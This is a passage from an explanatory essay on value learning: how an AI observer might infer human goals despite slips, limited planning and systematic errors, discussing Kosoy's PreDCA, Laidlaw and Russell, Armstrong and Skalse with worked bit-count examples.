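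The difficulty returns if the assistant wants to replace the person's probabilities with better ones. If it knows that the true chance of a breakdown is 30 per cent, it should pay up to £3 for the work if she stands to lose £10, but up to £15 if she stands to lose £50. So it needs to know which of her beliefs were mistaken, and it can't learn that from the product of probability and loss alone. Some models fit a person's false beliefs explicitly, but they need further assumptions. Kosoy suggests starting with the simpler case in which the observer already knows the person's prior.

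### What uncertain decisions reveal

Uncertainty can make goals easier to infer when the observer knows the probabilities. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows the traveller is healthy, no official will order a quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials who weigh these differently may make different decisions.

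The main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 20 per cent therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer can find c from the level of risk at which her decisions change.

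How many decisions this takes depends on how often patients fall near that level. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observer can estimate c to within ε after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of patients whose risk is close to c. If the patients' risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, 74 decisions would be enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. If every diagnosis were certain, no number of decisions would be enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any method of estimation there would be some value of c that it got wrong by at least ε half the time or more, for any ε below a quarter.

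The doctor doesn't have to be an ideal decision-maker. She might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the rest of the patient's records. If the observer knows which information she uses, and she uses it as well as possible, the number of decisions required follows the same formula. If the observer has to work out what she is ignoring, the result relies on an additional technical condition, and the number of decisions grows with the square of the precision required.

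Laidlaw and Russell also consider assuming only that the doctor's expected loss is close to the minimum, and find that this would not identify c even with unlimited data. Suppose that the patients' risks are spread evenly and that she treats everyone whose risk is at least 25 per cent, which is the best policy if a missed heart attack is three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If it is four times as bad, she should start at 20 per cent, but her expected loss is less than 2 per cent above the minimum. An observer who accepts any goal on which she does nearly this well cannot tell which ratio she has in mind. Ranking the goals by how well she does on them would favour the one that matches her actual threshold, but the ranking may not be reliable if she sometimes errs for other reasons.

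All these results assume that the doctor and the observer agree about the probabilities. Suppose the doctor starts treating patients when their risk of a heart attack reaches 20 per cent, but she believes that this risk is 40 per cent. This threshold means that she considers a missed heart attack one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but an observer who knows the true risk concludes that she considers it four times as bad. An assistant that acted on this conclusion with accurate probabilities would treat patients whom she would have sent home if she had known their true risk.

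## Slips, limited thinking and hard tasks

People also fall short in ways their beliefs do not explain. They press the wrong button, stop thinking too soon, or attempt something too difficult for them. A method that looks only for good overall results should tolerate all of this, but less well when one mistake has very bad consequences or when the person hardly ever succeeds.

### Slips

A slip is an error with no pattern that a short description could capture, such as misreading one price label. An observer may wrongly revise the inferred goal so that the slips look intended. For the shopper with two errors in twenty, listing both as exceptions took slightly more bits than it gained. Listing only one is worse, because naming it takes 4.3 bits and gains 3.3.

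For any list of errors without a pattern, the number of bits needed to name the errors is close to the gain. If someone makes k errors in n choices, the bits needed depend on how many lists have exactly k errors, and the gain depends on how many have k or fewer. When errors are rare, most lists with k or fewer errors have exactly k. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the gain never exceeds the bits needed by more than 0.17, however many choices there are. Even at 40 per cent, the excess stays below 1.6 bits. The original goal therefore stays slightly ahead, because stating the number of exceptions also takes bits.

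This calculation assumes that she would make the same two mistakes if she faced the same choices again, but most slips would not recur. Policies can include chance, so suppose she buys the cheaper brand 90 per cent of the time, whatever is on the shelf. On average she gets 18 of the twenty choices right, and she still scores 12.3 bits. Judged against a goal with two exceptions, she gets only 16.4 right on average and scores 9.6 bits, because no fixed list of exceptions matches her errors. After subtracting description lengths, the simpler goal leads by 12.7 bits instead of 2.3. But the observer needs to know that her errors vary from one time to the next, and cannot learn this from seeing each choice once.

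### A slip that costs £100

A single slip can weaken the evidence for a goal far more when the stakes are unequal. The person in the earlier example, who got nineteen £1 choices right and one £100 choice wrong, scored only about 1 bit on the goal of making money, and the best-fitting Boltzmann model gave no evidence for that goal. But a model in which she occasionally acts at random, at the same rate whatever the stakes, gives 14.3 bits, because it treats her as having a 5 per cent error rate.

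This last model is the right one if she pressed the wrong button, since a finger is no less likely to slip when £100 is at stake. An observer who ranks her list would reach a different conclusion. The description lengths in the table below are again illustrative.

| Goal | Agency score | Description length | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as much money as possible | 1 bit | 5 bits | −4 bits |
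| Make as much money as possible, but lose it on one named choice | 20 bits | 12 bits | 8 bits |
| Get as many choices right as possible, whatever they are worth | 15.6 bits | 5 bits | 10.6 bits |

Her real goal ranks last. The top-ranked goal treats £1 and £100 alike. This does no harm in these twenty choices, because an assistant pursuing that goal would still correct the expensive mistake. But it would also give up £100 to get two £1 choices right. To learn that she cares about the amounts, the observer needs to see her choose between a large sum and several small ones.

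Judging her policy instead of one day's results helps somewhat. If she has a 5 per cent chance of slipping on each choice, she makes £113 on average, which scores about 6 bits for the goal of making money. Facing many important choices also helps. Suppose ten of her 200 choices are worth £100 each and the rest £1 each, and she gets only one choice wrong, which is one of the ten. She scores 10.3 bits, enough to support a simple goal, although a perfect record would have scored 200.

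The stakes still matter, because people make large mistakes less often than small ones, as Kwon and colleagues found with their traffic lights. A noise model can allow for both this pattern and slips that happen whatever the stakes by adding a small fixed chance of random action to the Boltzmann formula. The ranking can't be adjusted in this way because it leaves out the causes of errors, which matter here.

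### A chess player who looks three moves ahead

Limited thinking produces a different kind of error. Suppose a chess player considers every line of play three moves ahead and chooses the one that leaves her with the most material (the total value of her pieces). She falls into any trap that takes more than three moves to work. We could infer that she wants to win but does not think far enough ahead, or that she wants the most material three moves from now and plays perfectly. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would refuse to sacrifice a queen even to win the game.

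The second account is hard to state as a goal because a utility function has to give a single number to the whole game, and her target changes with every move. On move 10 she is trying to have more material on move 13, and on move 11 she is trying to have more on move 14. Total material over the game doesn't work, because someone who wanted that would also care about a capture five moves away. For her play to count as perfect, the observer has to reward each move for being the one that a three-move search would choose. This copying goal contains her whole method of play, so it is about as complicated as her policy, and its net score is about zero.

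"Win" can do better if the observer counts computation as well as length when measuring complexity. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each side lead to about 700 million positions. On the scale Kosoy suggested, searching them all would add about 29 bits to a policy's complexity. If no policy of lower complexity wins as often as the player does, those bits count in favour of "win", because recognising a checkmate takes hardly any computation.

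Her policy also covers situations where the two accounts lead to different moves. If she sees a checkmate in two that costs her queen, she should play it only if she wants to win. When she is far ahead, she may have a move that draws the game by leaving her opponent with no legal move, and someone who cared only about material would not mind playing it. If she has an extra hour and wants to win, she will look further ahead and change some of her moves, but she has no reason to if she cares only about the next three moves.

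In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy similarly argues that when people learn about their irrational behaviour, they recognise it as irrational and change it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore prefers to attribute such behaviour to limited computation or information, errors that would vanish with enough experience, or noise, rather than to what people want.

### Estimating how far people look ahead

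An observer can also model limited thinking directly. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat a person as running a search that can stop at any time and return the best answer so far. They estimate how long the search ran, which they call the inference budget.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues trained neural networks on about 6 million moves from games between people. They then estimated search budgets from about 75,000 moves for which they knew the players' ratings and the time limits. The budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time. Estimating a separate budget for each group improved the predictions only slightly. With players grouped by rating, the model correctly predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.6 per cent when everyone had the same budget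 and 42.1 per cent with no search. These results are evidence that people think for different lengths of time. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so they did not test whether an observer could distinguish that goal from another, such as holding more material.

Jacob and colleagues inferred goals in a simulation of five artificial agents, which looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The observer had to estimate both how far each agent looked ahead and how much it valued each exit. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent and showed no significant difference between the agents. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the exits' values, which would mean that an observer can know exactly how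 far ahead an agent looks and still be wrong about what it wants.

Planning depth is hard to measure precisely in chess because the game is so complex. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They estimated that people look four to six turns ahead, counting both players' turns (as reported in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, 2026), and that experts look further.

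The same person also thinks harder about some positions than others. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined fast online games between strong players and found that they thought longest when the best move was only about a tenth of a pawn better than the next best. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents a program meant to play like a person, which searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Thinking time is only indirect evidence of depth, since a player may spend it comparing more moves instead of looking further ahead.

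Outside board games, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. They fitted one reward function for each task but let the planning depth vary with the situation. Their model predicted 65 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 72 per cent in the highway task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. (A model that simply imitated people did better than either.)

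The inferred goals differed much less between the two methods than the predictions did. The inferred rewards correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not far below the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. This is mildly reassuring for observers who get the planning depth wrong, but stepping into traffic has consequences within seconds, and a mistaken depth might matter more for decisions with distant consequences, such as those about a pension. On the highway, estimates of how much each person's planning depth changed near other cars barely agreed between training runs.

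Real players make slips and also think too little. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* allows for both by adding random noise to a limited search and making the simulated player overlook some features of the board. Limited thinking can also cause errors that follow a pattern. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, people looking for a winning move concentrated on the sequences their own last move opened up, and so overlooked their opponent's winning moves. An error like this takes few bits to describe, so it is easier to mistake for a goal.

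### Modest success at hard tasks

Someone who usually fails can still get a high agency score if the task is hard enough. Suppose she attempts ten separate tasks and we count her successes.

| Chance that a random policy succeeds at each task | Her successes out of ten | Agency score |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 10 | 0.1 bits |
| 50 per cent | 7 | 2.5 bits |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 10 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 bits |
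| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 6.7 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 23 bits |

Three successes at the hardest tasks are much better evidence of a goal than a perfect record at tasks where half of all policies succeed. This seems right, because hardly anyone solves three difficult mathematical problems by accident. A perfect record at very easy tasks is almost no evidence of a goal, since a person would probably have succeeded at them whatever they wanted.

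Failing at something easy should count against the idea that a person wanted it, and it does once we consider goals that include other things as well. Her score on the original goal alone doesn't reflect this. If she never succeeds, that score is zero whether the tasks were easy or hard, because every policy does at least as well as complete failure.

Suppose she succeeds at all ten tasks, each of which half of policies succeed at, and fails at an eleventh. On a goal that leaves out the eleventh task, she scores 10 bits. If 99 per cent of policies succeed at that task, including it in her goal lowers the score to 6.6 bits, so the observer has some reason to think that she doesn't care about it. If only one policy in 1,000 succeeds, including it lowers the score by about a hundredth of a bit. If no policy succeeds, including it doesn't change the score, and her failure gives the observer no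 evidence about whether she cares. For example, someone who would love to cure her mother's dementia may behave exactly like someone who wouldn't bother, if neither has any idea how to do it.

### Weak ability and weak interest

The person who got seven out of ten in the table may have been trying hard at something she isn't good at, or paying little attention to something she could do well. Her score is 2.5 bits either way. An assistant should help her in the first case and perhaps leave her alone in the second.

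In *Focus*, Adam Shimi (2020) argued that we should separate how hard a system is trying from how well it does. The Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but we would still say it was trying to win. The agency score partly addresses this objection, because it compares AlphaGo with policies in general, and almost all of them play Go far worse. But if the score counted only games against AlphaZero, and AlphaGo lost them all, AlphaGo would do no better than a program that moved at random and would score zero.

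Shimi proposed comparing the system with learners instead. We give a learner a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, train it by reinforcement learning, and collect its policies from every stage of training. A system's "focus" on the goal is high if its behaviour is close to at least one of these policies. A weak player who loses the way a half-trained learner does would then count as trying to win.

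It is hard to decide how much training a learner needs before its policy counts. If it needs none, every policy counts, because a learner could have started with any of them. Shimi suggested that the learner should have updated its estimate of every situation at least once. Joe Collman replied that a learner that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable, while almost any policy would meet a weaker reading of the condition. Shimi agreed that the condition was unconvincing and said he had no better one.

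Rohin Shah objected that the condition would also penalise ignorance. Someone who likes sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. A learner that had already updated on every situation would know to avoid the fruit, so the person would seem less focused on sweetness than she is. Shimi called the example "spot on" but added that her focus could still be high if such mistakes were rare.

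A ranking deals better with two other problems raised in the discussion. Collman did not want to call a system that fetches him bananas fully focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". A system is always at least as focused on a looser goal as on a stricter one, so Shimi wanted to give trivial goals less weight. The agency score already does something like this, because more policies succeed at a looser goal.

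Michele Campolo described a long row of positions in which an agent can step forward or return to the start. One agent wants to reach a certain position, and another wants to reach the next one. They behave differently at only one point, so each seems highly focused on the other's goal. In a ranking, the first agent scores zero on the second agent's goal because it always turns back one step too soon. The second agent does well on the first agent's goal because it passes through that position on its way.

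Neither measure separates ability from interest, but xuan, who works on goal inference, suggests a starting point in a comment. An agent can fail because it spends little time searching, which xuan relates to effort, or because it has a poor sense of which plans are promising, which xuan relates to competence. Effort is some evidence of interest, but it is hard to interpret on its own. The chess players in the study by Jacob and colleagues seemed to search more against stronger opponents, so a player who searches little in one game may only have expected to win easily.

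Changing only the difficulty gives clearer evidence. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that walks to an orange star rather than a blue one, unless the route to the orange star is hard to find. The hard route is no longer than the easy one, so the agent isn't avoiding a longer walk. If it wants the orange star but can't find the way, a hint such as "move right" at the start would help it. A commenter on *Focus* proposed showing the agent a better way and seeing whether it uses it, which is much the same test.

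Giving someone advice doesn't conclusively show whether they lack ability or interest, because people may ignore good advice they don't trust or follow it to be polite. But without a hint, more time or a larger prize, people who lack ability may behave identically to people who lack interest, and the observer can then only prefer whichever explanation is shorter to describe.

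## Consistent errors that are read as goals

An observer who prefers short explanations can go wrong when a mistake is easy to describe. Suppose a woman wants to eat healthily and mostly does, but says yes whenever someone offers her dessert. The observer has little reason to include slips such as misread price labels in her goal, because listing them takes about as many bits as it saves in describing her behaviour. But her dessert habit takes only a few words to describe, however many desserts she eats, so the observer may conclude that she wants to eat healthily except when someone offers her dessert.

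### What an exception gains and costs

Let U be her real goal and U′ a goal that counts the error as correct. The observer prefers U′ when

A(U′) − A(U) > K(U′) − K(U),

where A is the agency score and K is the description length. The left side is the improvement in fit from treating the error as intended, and the right side is the number of extra bits needed to describe it.

Suppose she makes 100 equally important choices about food and gets ten wrong, and the reference distribution makes all 2¹⁰⁰ lists of choices equally likely. About 1.9 × 10¹³ of those lists contain ten errors or fewer, so she scores 55.9 bits on her real goal. She scores 100 bits, or 44.1 more, on a goal that endorses all ten errors, because only her own list satisfies that goal perfectly.

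If the ten errors are scattered, saying which of the 100 choices they are takes 44.0 bits. Saying that there are exceptions, and how many, takes a few more, so the observer gains nothing by adding them to the goal. But if all ten errors are desserts, 12 bits might be enough to describe them. (The description lengths here and below are illustrative, and the calculations are worked out from the definitions rather than taken from Kosoy.)

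| Goal | Errors by this standard | Agency score | Description length | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat healthily | 10 | 55.9 bits | 10 bits | 45.9 bits |
| Eat healthily, with ten listed exceptions | 0 | 100 bits | 60 bits | 40 bits |
| Eat healthily, except when someone offers dessert | 0 | 100 bits | 22 bits | 78 bits |

The goal with the dessert exception leads by about 32 bits, so PreDCA would assign it more than four billion times the probability of her real goal.

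More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 1,000 choices and 100 desserts, she scores about 535 bits on her real goal and 1,000 on the wrong one. The gap has grown to about 465 bits, while the exception still takes only 12 bits to describe. The wrong goal comes out ahead after only about 30 choices, three of them errors. A rarer mistake only delays this, since if she errs once in 100 choices, 200 choices with two errors are enough.

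The goal with the exception can still lead even if she sometimes refuses. Suppose people offer her dessert on 16 of the 100 occasions and she accepts ten times. This goal now counts her six refusals as errors, but it leads by 1.9 bits. With 17 offers and seven refusals, it falls behind by 1.9 bits. With ten times as much data in those proportions, it would lead by about 90 bits.

### When the reference distribution favours simple policies

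If every list is equally likely, she gets separate credit for each dessert, as if each were an unrelated decision. A simplicity prior treats the habit as a single rule. Up to a constant, her agency score for a goal is then at most the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well on that goal as she does. The rule for eating healthily at 1,000 meals is no longer than the rule for 100, so the gap between the two goals stops growing as meals are added.

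Which goal wins now depends on how hard it is to match her performance on each. Suppose a 30-bit rule picks the healthy dish every time, and no shorter rule gets even 90 per cent of the choices right. That rule does better than she does on her real goal, so she scores 30 bits on it. Matching her on the wrong goal takes the same rule plus the dessert exception, or 42 bits. The two goals tie because the exception adds 12 bits to both the policy and the goal.

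Now suppose she knows a great deal about nutrition, so that a policy needs 60 bits to match her choices outside dessert. A rough rule that favours vegetables and forbids dessert might take only 25 bits. It gets every dessert choice right, so it can make ten mistakes elsewhere and still get 90 of the 100 choices right. She then scores only 25 bits on her real goal, but 72 on the wrong one. People sometimes reason in the same way. If a colleague answers every email within the hour except the ones about the office party, we usually assume that she doesn't want to answer those, rather than that she finds them difficult.

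We infer her real goal if the mistake comes from the way she pursues it. Suppose she judges food by the front of the packet, which usually works but leads her to buy sugary snacks with pictures of fruit on them. If no shorter method does as well, she scores 60 bits on either goal, because a policy that uses her method already makes the mistake. Describing the wrong goal still takes 12 extra bits, to specify that those snacks are fine.

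| Where the error comes from | Score on the real goal | Score on the goal with the exception | Lead of the goal with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An added habit, when healthy eating needs one simple rule | 30 bits | 42 bits | 0 bits |
| An added habit, when she is very skilled at everything else | 25 bits | 72 bits | 35 bits |
| The method she uses for all her choices | 60 bits | 60 bits | −12 bits |

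A simplicity prior helps most with errors from a person's general way of thinking, like those of a chess player who looks only three moves ahead, and least when a capable person has one fault that would be easy to avoid.

### Changing course after a correction

Kosoy has argued that people usually change irrational behaviour once they learn about it. (She also suspects that much of the research on human irrationality does not replicate.) A policy includes what the woman would do if someone pointed out her mistake, so her response can be evidence against the wrong goal.

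Suppose a doctor then tells her how much sugar is in the desserts, and she refuses every dessert offered in her next 100 choices. We again use a uniform reference distribution, which was the least favourable to her real goal. Her ten refusals are now errors under the goal with the dessert exception, and the ten desserts she chose earlier are errors under her real goal. The two goals therefore fit equally well, but her real goal is 12 bits shorter.

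But the observer can revise the wrong goal so that dessert is fine until someone objects. This might take another five bits, and it makes all 200 choices correct. The observer can also keep her real goal and suppose that she at first believed desserts were harmless.

| Account of her behaviour | Errors in 200 choices | Agency score | Description length | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to eat healthily | 10 | 145.6 bits | 10 bits | 135.6 bits |
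| She wants to eat healthily, except for dessert | 10 | 145.6 bits | 22 bits | 123.6 bits |
| She wants to eat healthily, except for dessert until someone objects | 0 | 200 bits | 27 bits | 173 bits |
| She wants to eat healthily and at first believed desserts were harmless | 0 | 200 bits | 22 bits | 178 bits |

The account with the mistaken belief is ahead by only five bits, but its lead should grow if she responds to many kinds of evidence. For example, she might change her mind after reading a label or seeing the results of a blood test. The revised goal would have to list each of these as an objection, while the belief account needs no additions, because anyone who wanted to be healthy would respond to all of them.

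This supports one of Kosoy's explanations of irrational behaviour, that people lack information. Another of her explanations is that people make errors that vanish with experience. These errors are similar, but a uniform reference distribution still handles them badly. If a person eats ten desserts in her first 100 choices and none in the next 900, a goal that counts the early desserts as correct gains about 78 bits, which is more than it takes to describe the exception and when it ends. With a simplicity prior, a policy that learns from experience stops choosing dessert without needing a separate instruction.

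The argument also depends on knowing the person's whole policy, including how she would respond to corrections nobody has made. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks how an assistant that only watches people could know what they would do in situations that never arise. Kosoy answers that the assistant would identify the person as a program that the universe is running, which would determine her response to any input. Without something like this, the observer has to guess how she would respond, and the guess may depend on what the observer already thinks she wants.

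### A smoker who wants to stop

Correcting people reveals less about their goals when they already know about the mistake. Suppose a woman smokes after meals, although she has known for years that smoking is dangerous. She says she wants to stop, sometimes throws away a full packet, and has asked her partner to hide the lighter.

Suppose she makes 1,000 choices that affect her health. She smokes on 100 occasions, takes steps to stop on ten, and gets all the others right. With a uniform reference distribution, her net scores would be as follows.

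| Goal | Errors by this standard | Agency score | Description length | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 100 | 535 bits | 10 bits | 525 bits |
| Stay healthy, but smoke after meals | 10 | 922 bits | 22 bits | 900 bits |
| Stay healthy, but smoke after meals and keep trying to stop | 0 | 1,000 bits | 34 bits | 966 bits |

An assistant that accepted the last goal might light her cigarette after lunch and help hide the lighter before dinner.

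A simplicity prior may not help much. "Never smoke" is a very short policy, so the reference distribution contains many policies that avoid the smoker's mistake. The method measures difficulty by how long a policy takes to describe, and perhaps by how much computation it needs, but giving up cigarettes isn't hard in either of these ways.

An observer could compare a smoker only with policies that someone with her cravings could follow. Few of those policies would do much better than hers, so her score on staying healthy would rise. But the observer would first have to decide that a craving is an obstacle to getting what she wants, rather than simply a desire to smoke.

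Kosoy's list of explanations for irrational behaviour includes effects that are "not part of the cognitive algorithm", and nicotine's effect on the smoker's brain might be one of them. But the smoker's behaviour is the same however we classify that effect, so an observer can't classify it from her behaviour alone.

Stuart Armstrong describes a simple agent with this problem in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent keeps pressing one button, and an outsider can press a switch to move it to a second button or back again. We know its whole algorithm, but we can still explain its behaviour in several ways. It may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides that desire as coercive brain surgery might. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from pressing the first, as if from an annoying social obligation. Or it may always do what it wants, and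 the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing.

A smoker's craving could work in any of three ways. If it overrides what she wants, she wants to stop. If it frees her from worrying about what other people think, she wants to smoke. If it changes what she wants, she wants different things at different times.

Corrections can raise the same question. A doctor's warning may persuade one person to stop smoking, and an advertisement may persuade another to start. We call the first a correction because we think the doctor helped the patient get what she already wanted. The observer can support this with the belief account if the patient learned something new from the warning, but not if she already knew it.

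### Treating regret as evidence

Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions, which can't come from observation. In *Normative assumptions*, his 2017 post about regret, Armstrong argues that such assumptions are part of how we define what the person wants, rather than a way to find a reward that was already there. An observer can include them in the prior or apply them as an extra update after certain observations.

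One such assumption is that when people express regret, they are usually telling the truth about what they wanted. In Armstrong's example, someone who is randomly given either a sword or an iPhone says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. An observer who treats her words only as actions learns what she says after each gift, but not which gift she prefers. If the observer takes her regret at face value, the observer can infer that she prefers the sword.

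Even this leaves the strange possibility that she wanted the sword and wanted to hide that desire, but was hopeless at lying. Armstrong would test this by watching whether she tries to get the sword when she has the chance. He can then use simplicity to rule out the explanation that she is good at getting swords but bad at talking about them. Kosoy's assumption that people are fairly competent would make this explanation unlikely from the start, so the two approaches can be combined.

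For the smoker, the regret assumption gives the answer most people would give, but the amount of regret it takes depends on the reference distribution. If she is nine times as likely to express regret after a mistake as after doing what she wanted, each expression of regret provides 3.2 bits of evidence, and 100 of them provide 317 bits. That is not enough with a uniform reference distribution, where the goal that endorses all her behaviour leads by 441 bits. For 100 expressions of regret to close that gap, each would have to be about 21 times as likely after a mistake.

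With a simplicity prior, the lead might be only 35 bits, as it was for the skilled eater. Twelve expressions of regret would outweigh it, and each further one would strengthen the case, because the lead no longer grows with the number of cigarettes.

These figures treat each regret as independent evidence, but if she apologises mainly to please her partner, the observer may learn little more from 100 apologies than from one. Armstrong gives a similar example, in which someone talks about a present to the beloved but formal relative who gave it to her. He concedes that the assumption holds only in some contexts, and that specifying them makes it much more complicated. This weakens the argument from simplicity, because a complicated account of when to believe her may be no shorter than a complicated account of what she wants.

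He suggests asking people whether the regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine, which requires another assumption about their answers. He also warns against relying on regret alone, since an assistant might then only try to minimise regret. A commenter imagines a person who regrets every choice she makes. Her regret would reveal nothing about her preferences.

### Someone who never accepts correction

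A man refuses to take tablets for his blood pressure, has no regrets, and dismisses whatever evidence his doctor shows him. He may want to live a long time and wrongly believe that the tablets are useless, or he may want to live a long time without taking tablets.

His stubbornness can lead the observer to the wrong explanation. Under Kosoy's 2020 measure, a strange belief adds more bits the more strongly a person holds it. If it would take evidence of a million to one to change his mind, the belief adds about 20 bits. A dislike of tablets might add only 12 bits to his goal, however much evidence he ignores. So the more evidence he dismisses, the more the method favours the conclusion that he dislikes tablets. Her 2023 measure is better here, because a short phrase can describe even complete certainty. The two explanations then take about the same number of bits, and the observer has little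 reason to choose either.

What he says may help. He tells his doctor that the tablets don't work, which suggests a false belief, since someone who disliked them could just say so. But the observer has to assume that he is giving his real reason. In *Normative assumptions*, a second post with the same main title, Armstrong considers relying more generally on what people say about their values. People sometimes lie or mislead, and their biases affect what they say. We could train a system to detect this on examples of lies and half-truths, but people would have to label the examples, and their labels might be biased too.

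People still agree about some mistakes. Armstrong discusses anchoring, in which people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. He has never heard anyone argue that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. He then imagines a version in which the seller compliments or insults the buyer instead, with the same effect on the offer, and a third in which this exchange is broadcast to the world. He would call the first case a bias and the last perfectly rational, with the private compliment or insult somewhere in between.

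The behaviour is similar in all three cases, so the judgement must come from what we think people care about. Armstrong concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter". He adds that we tend to explain ourselves by a few complex emotions and preferences, and to dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks. An observer could apply this by penalising goals with isolated exceptions, which would count against both the dessert exception and the dislike of tablets. But the penalty would have to exceed the exception's lead, and it would also count against isolated preferences that people really have.

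A commenter on that post made a related point about money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave someone with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. A person who enjoyed making the trades would just be paying for entertainment, though economists often treat falling for a money pump as proof of irrationality. The commenter thought we could learn what people care about only from psychology, not from a policy alone. Nearly everyone would assume that the man with the tablets would rather live than avoid a small daily nuisance, and they would probably be right, but his behaviour doesn't show it.

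Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, separates "best fit" methods, which look for the utility function that suits a person best, from "modelled irrationality", which labels particular biases and specifies how to correct for them. Kosoy's method is closest to the first. Armstrong suggests one version of it in which we decide in advance how complex human values are and choose the best-fitting function at that level. This would not solve the dessert problem, because an observer who allowed 22 bits would choose the goal with the exception. The observer would need to know the right complexity to within a few bits. Armstrong thought the best approach might be some automated form of modelled irrationality. This seems right for consistent errors, because a list of known biases provides the information that a ranking lacks, although the list may be wrong or incomplete.

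Such a list would miss mistakes that nobody has noticed. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, worries that human biases may be too numerous and too systematic for even a very capable framework to separate what people agree on from the quirks of a civilisation. People don't regret a mistake if none of them realise they are making it. They might change their minds if someone showed them the error, so the argument from correction could still apply. But the observer would need to know how they would respond to a criticism that no one has yet thought of. Soto adds that mistaking such a quirk for a value could have awful consequences.

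### What a person would want on reflection

The method can also leave out part of what someone wants because it takes too long to describe. A commenter on PreDCA compared two goals. The first is happiness, measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The second is what people would value as happiness if they were much wiser, which would not include brains kept in vats and made to feel good. The second goal is probably more complicated, but an ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, so the method would give the first a higher probability. If the second took 50 more bits to describe, the first would be 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as probable.

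Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives an early example of a simpler goal standing in for the intended one. A system that learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In ordinary life, making people smile and making them happy usually go together, so a record of ordinary behaviour gives little reason to infer that the goal is happiness, which takes longer to describe.

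The commenter's argument depends on the two goals fitting equally well, but a whole policy should include choices where they conflict. For example, most people would refuse a drug that made them blissful and helpless. With a uniform reference distribution, six such refusals in 1,000 choices would cancel the simple goal's advantage. It would lose about 50 bits, because about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ of the possible lists of choices contain six errors or fewer.

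Unfortunately, the observer has a shorter way to explain the refusals. Adding "but no drugs" to the simple goal might take 12 bits, and the amended goal would score 38 bits better than the wiser one. If she also refused to have her brain kept in a vat, the observer could add another short exception. The amended goal would fit every refusal in her policy but could still be wrong about anything her policy doesn't cover.

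A policy covers some reflection, since it includes what she would do after reading widely or thinking about a question for a year. But *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's broader description of what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". No situation would make her think faster than her brain allows, so her policy doesn't show what she would choose if she could think faster. The same article contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical simulation will end. An observer would find it hard to predict the computer scientist's interests from how a hunter-gatherer lives, even if the hunter-gatherer would come to share them after enough teaching.

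The penalty on complicated goals can't easily solve both problems, because an exception takes the same number of bits to describe whether the person would defend it or regret it. A heavier penalty would remove more exceptions like the one for dessert, but it would also remove more of the detail that people would insist on if asked. A lighter penalty would keep more of the mistakes along with that detail.

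## What theorems and experiments show about a wrong model of human error

The evidence about how well a ranking of policies copes with human error is indirect, because nobody can calculate the agency score exactly or observe the whole policy it requires. The evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning with other models of error, mostly the Boltzmann model, and only some of the results apply to a ranking.

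In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse argues that any model of human error will be partly wrong, because anyone with a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would also know how to build a general artificial intelligence. He thinks we should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning unless a nearly correct model of error leads to a nearly correct goal.

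### Which wrong models still recover the goal

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models of human behaviour can contain and still give an acceptable reward function. They assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the person's policy exactly. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce this policy if the model were right. Skalse and Abate check whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order, which is a stricter test.

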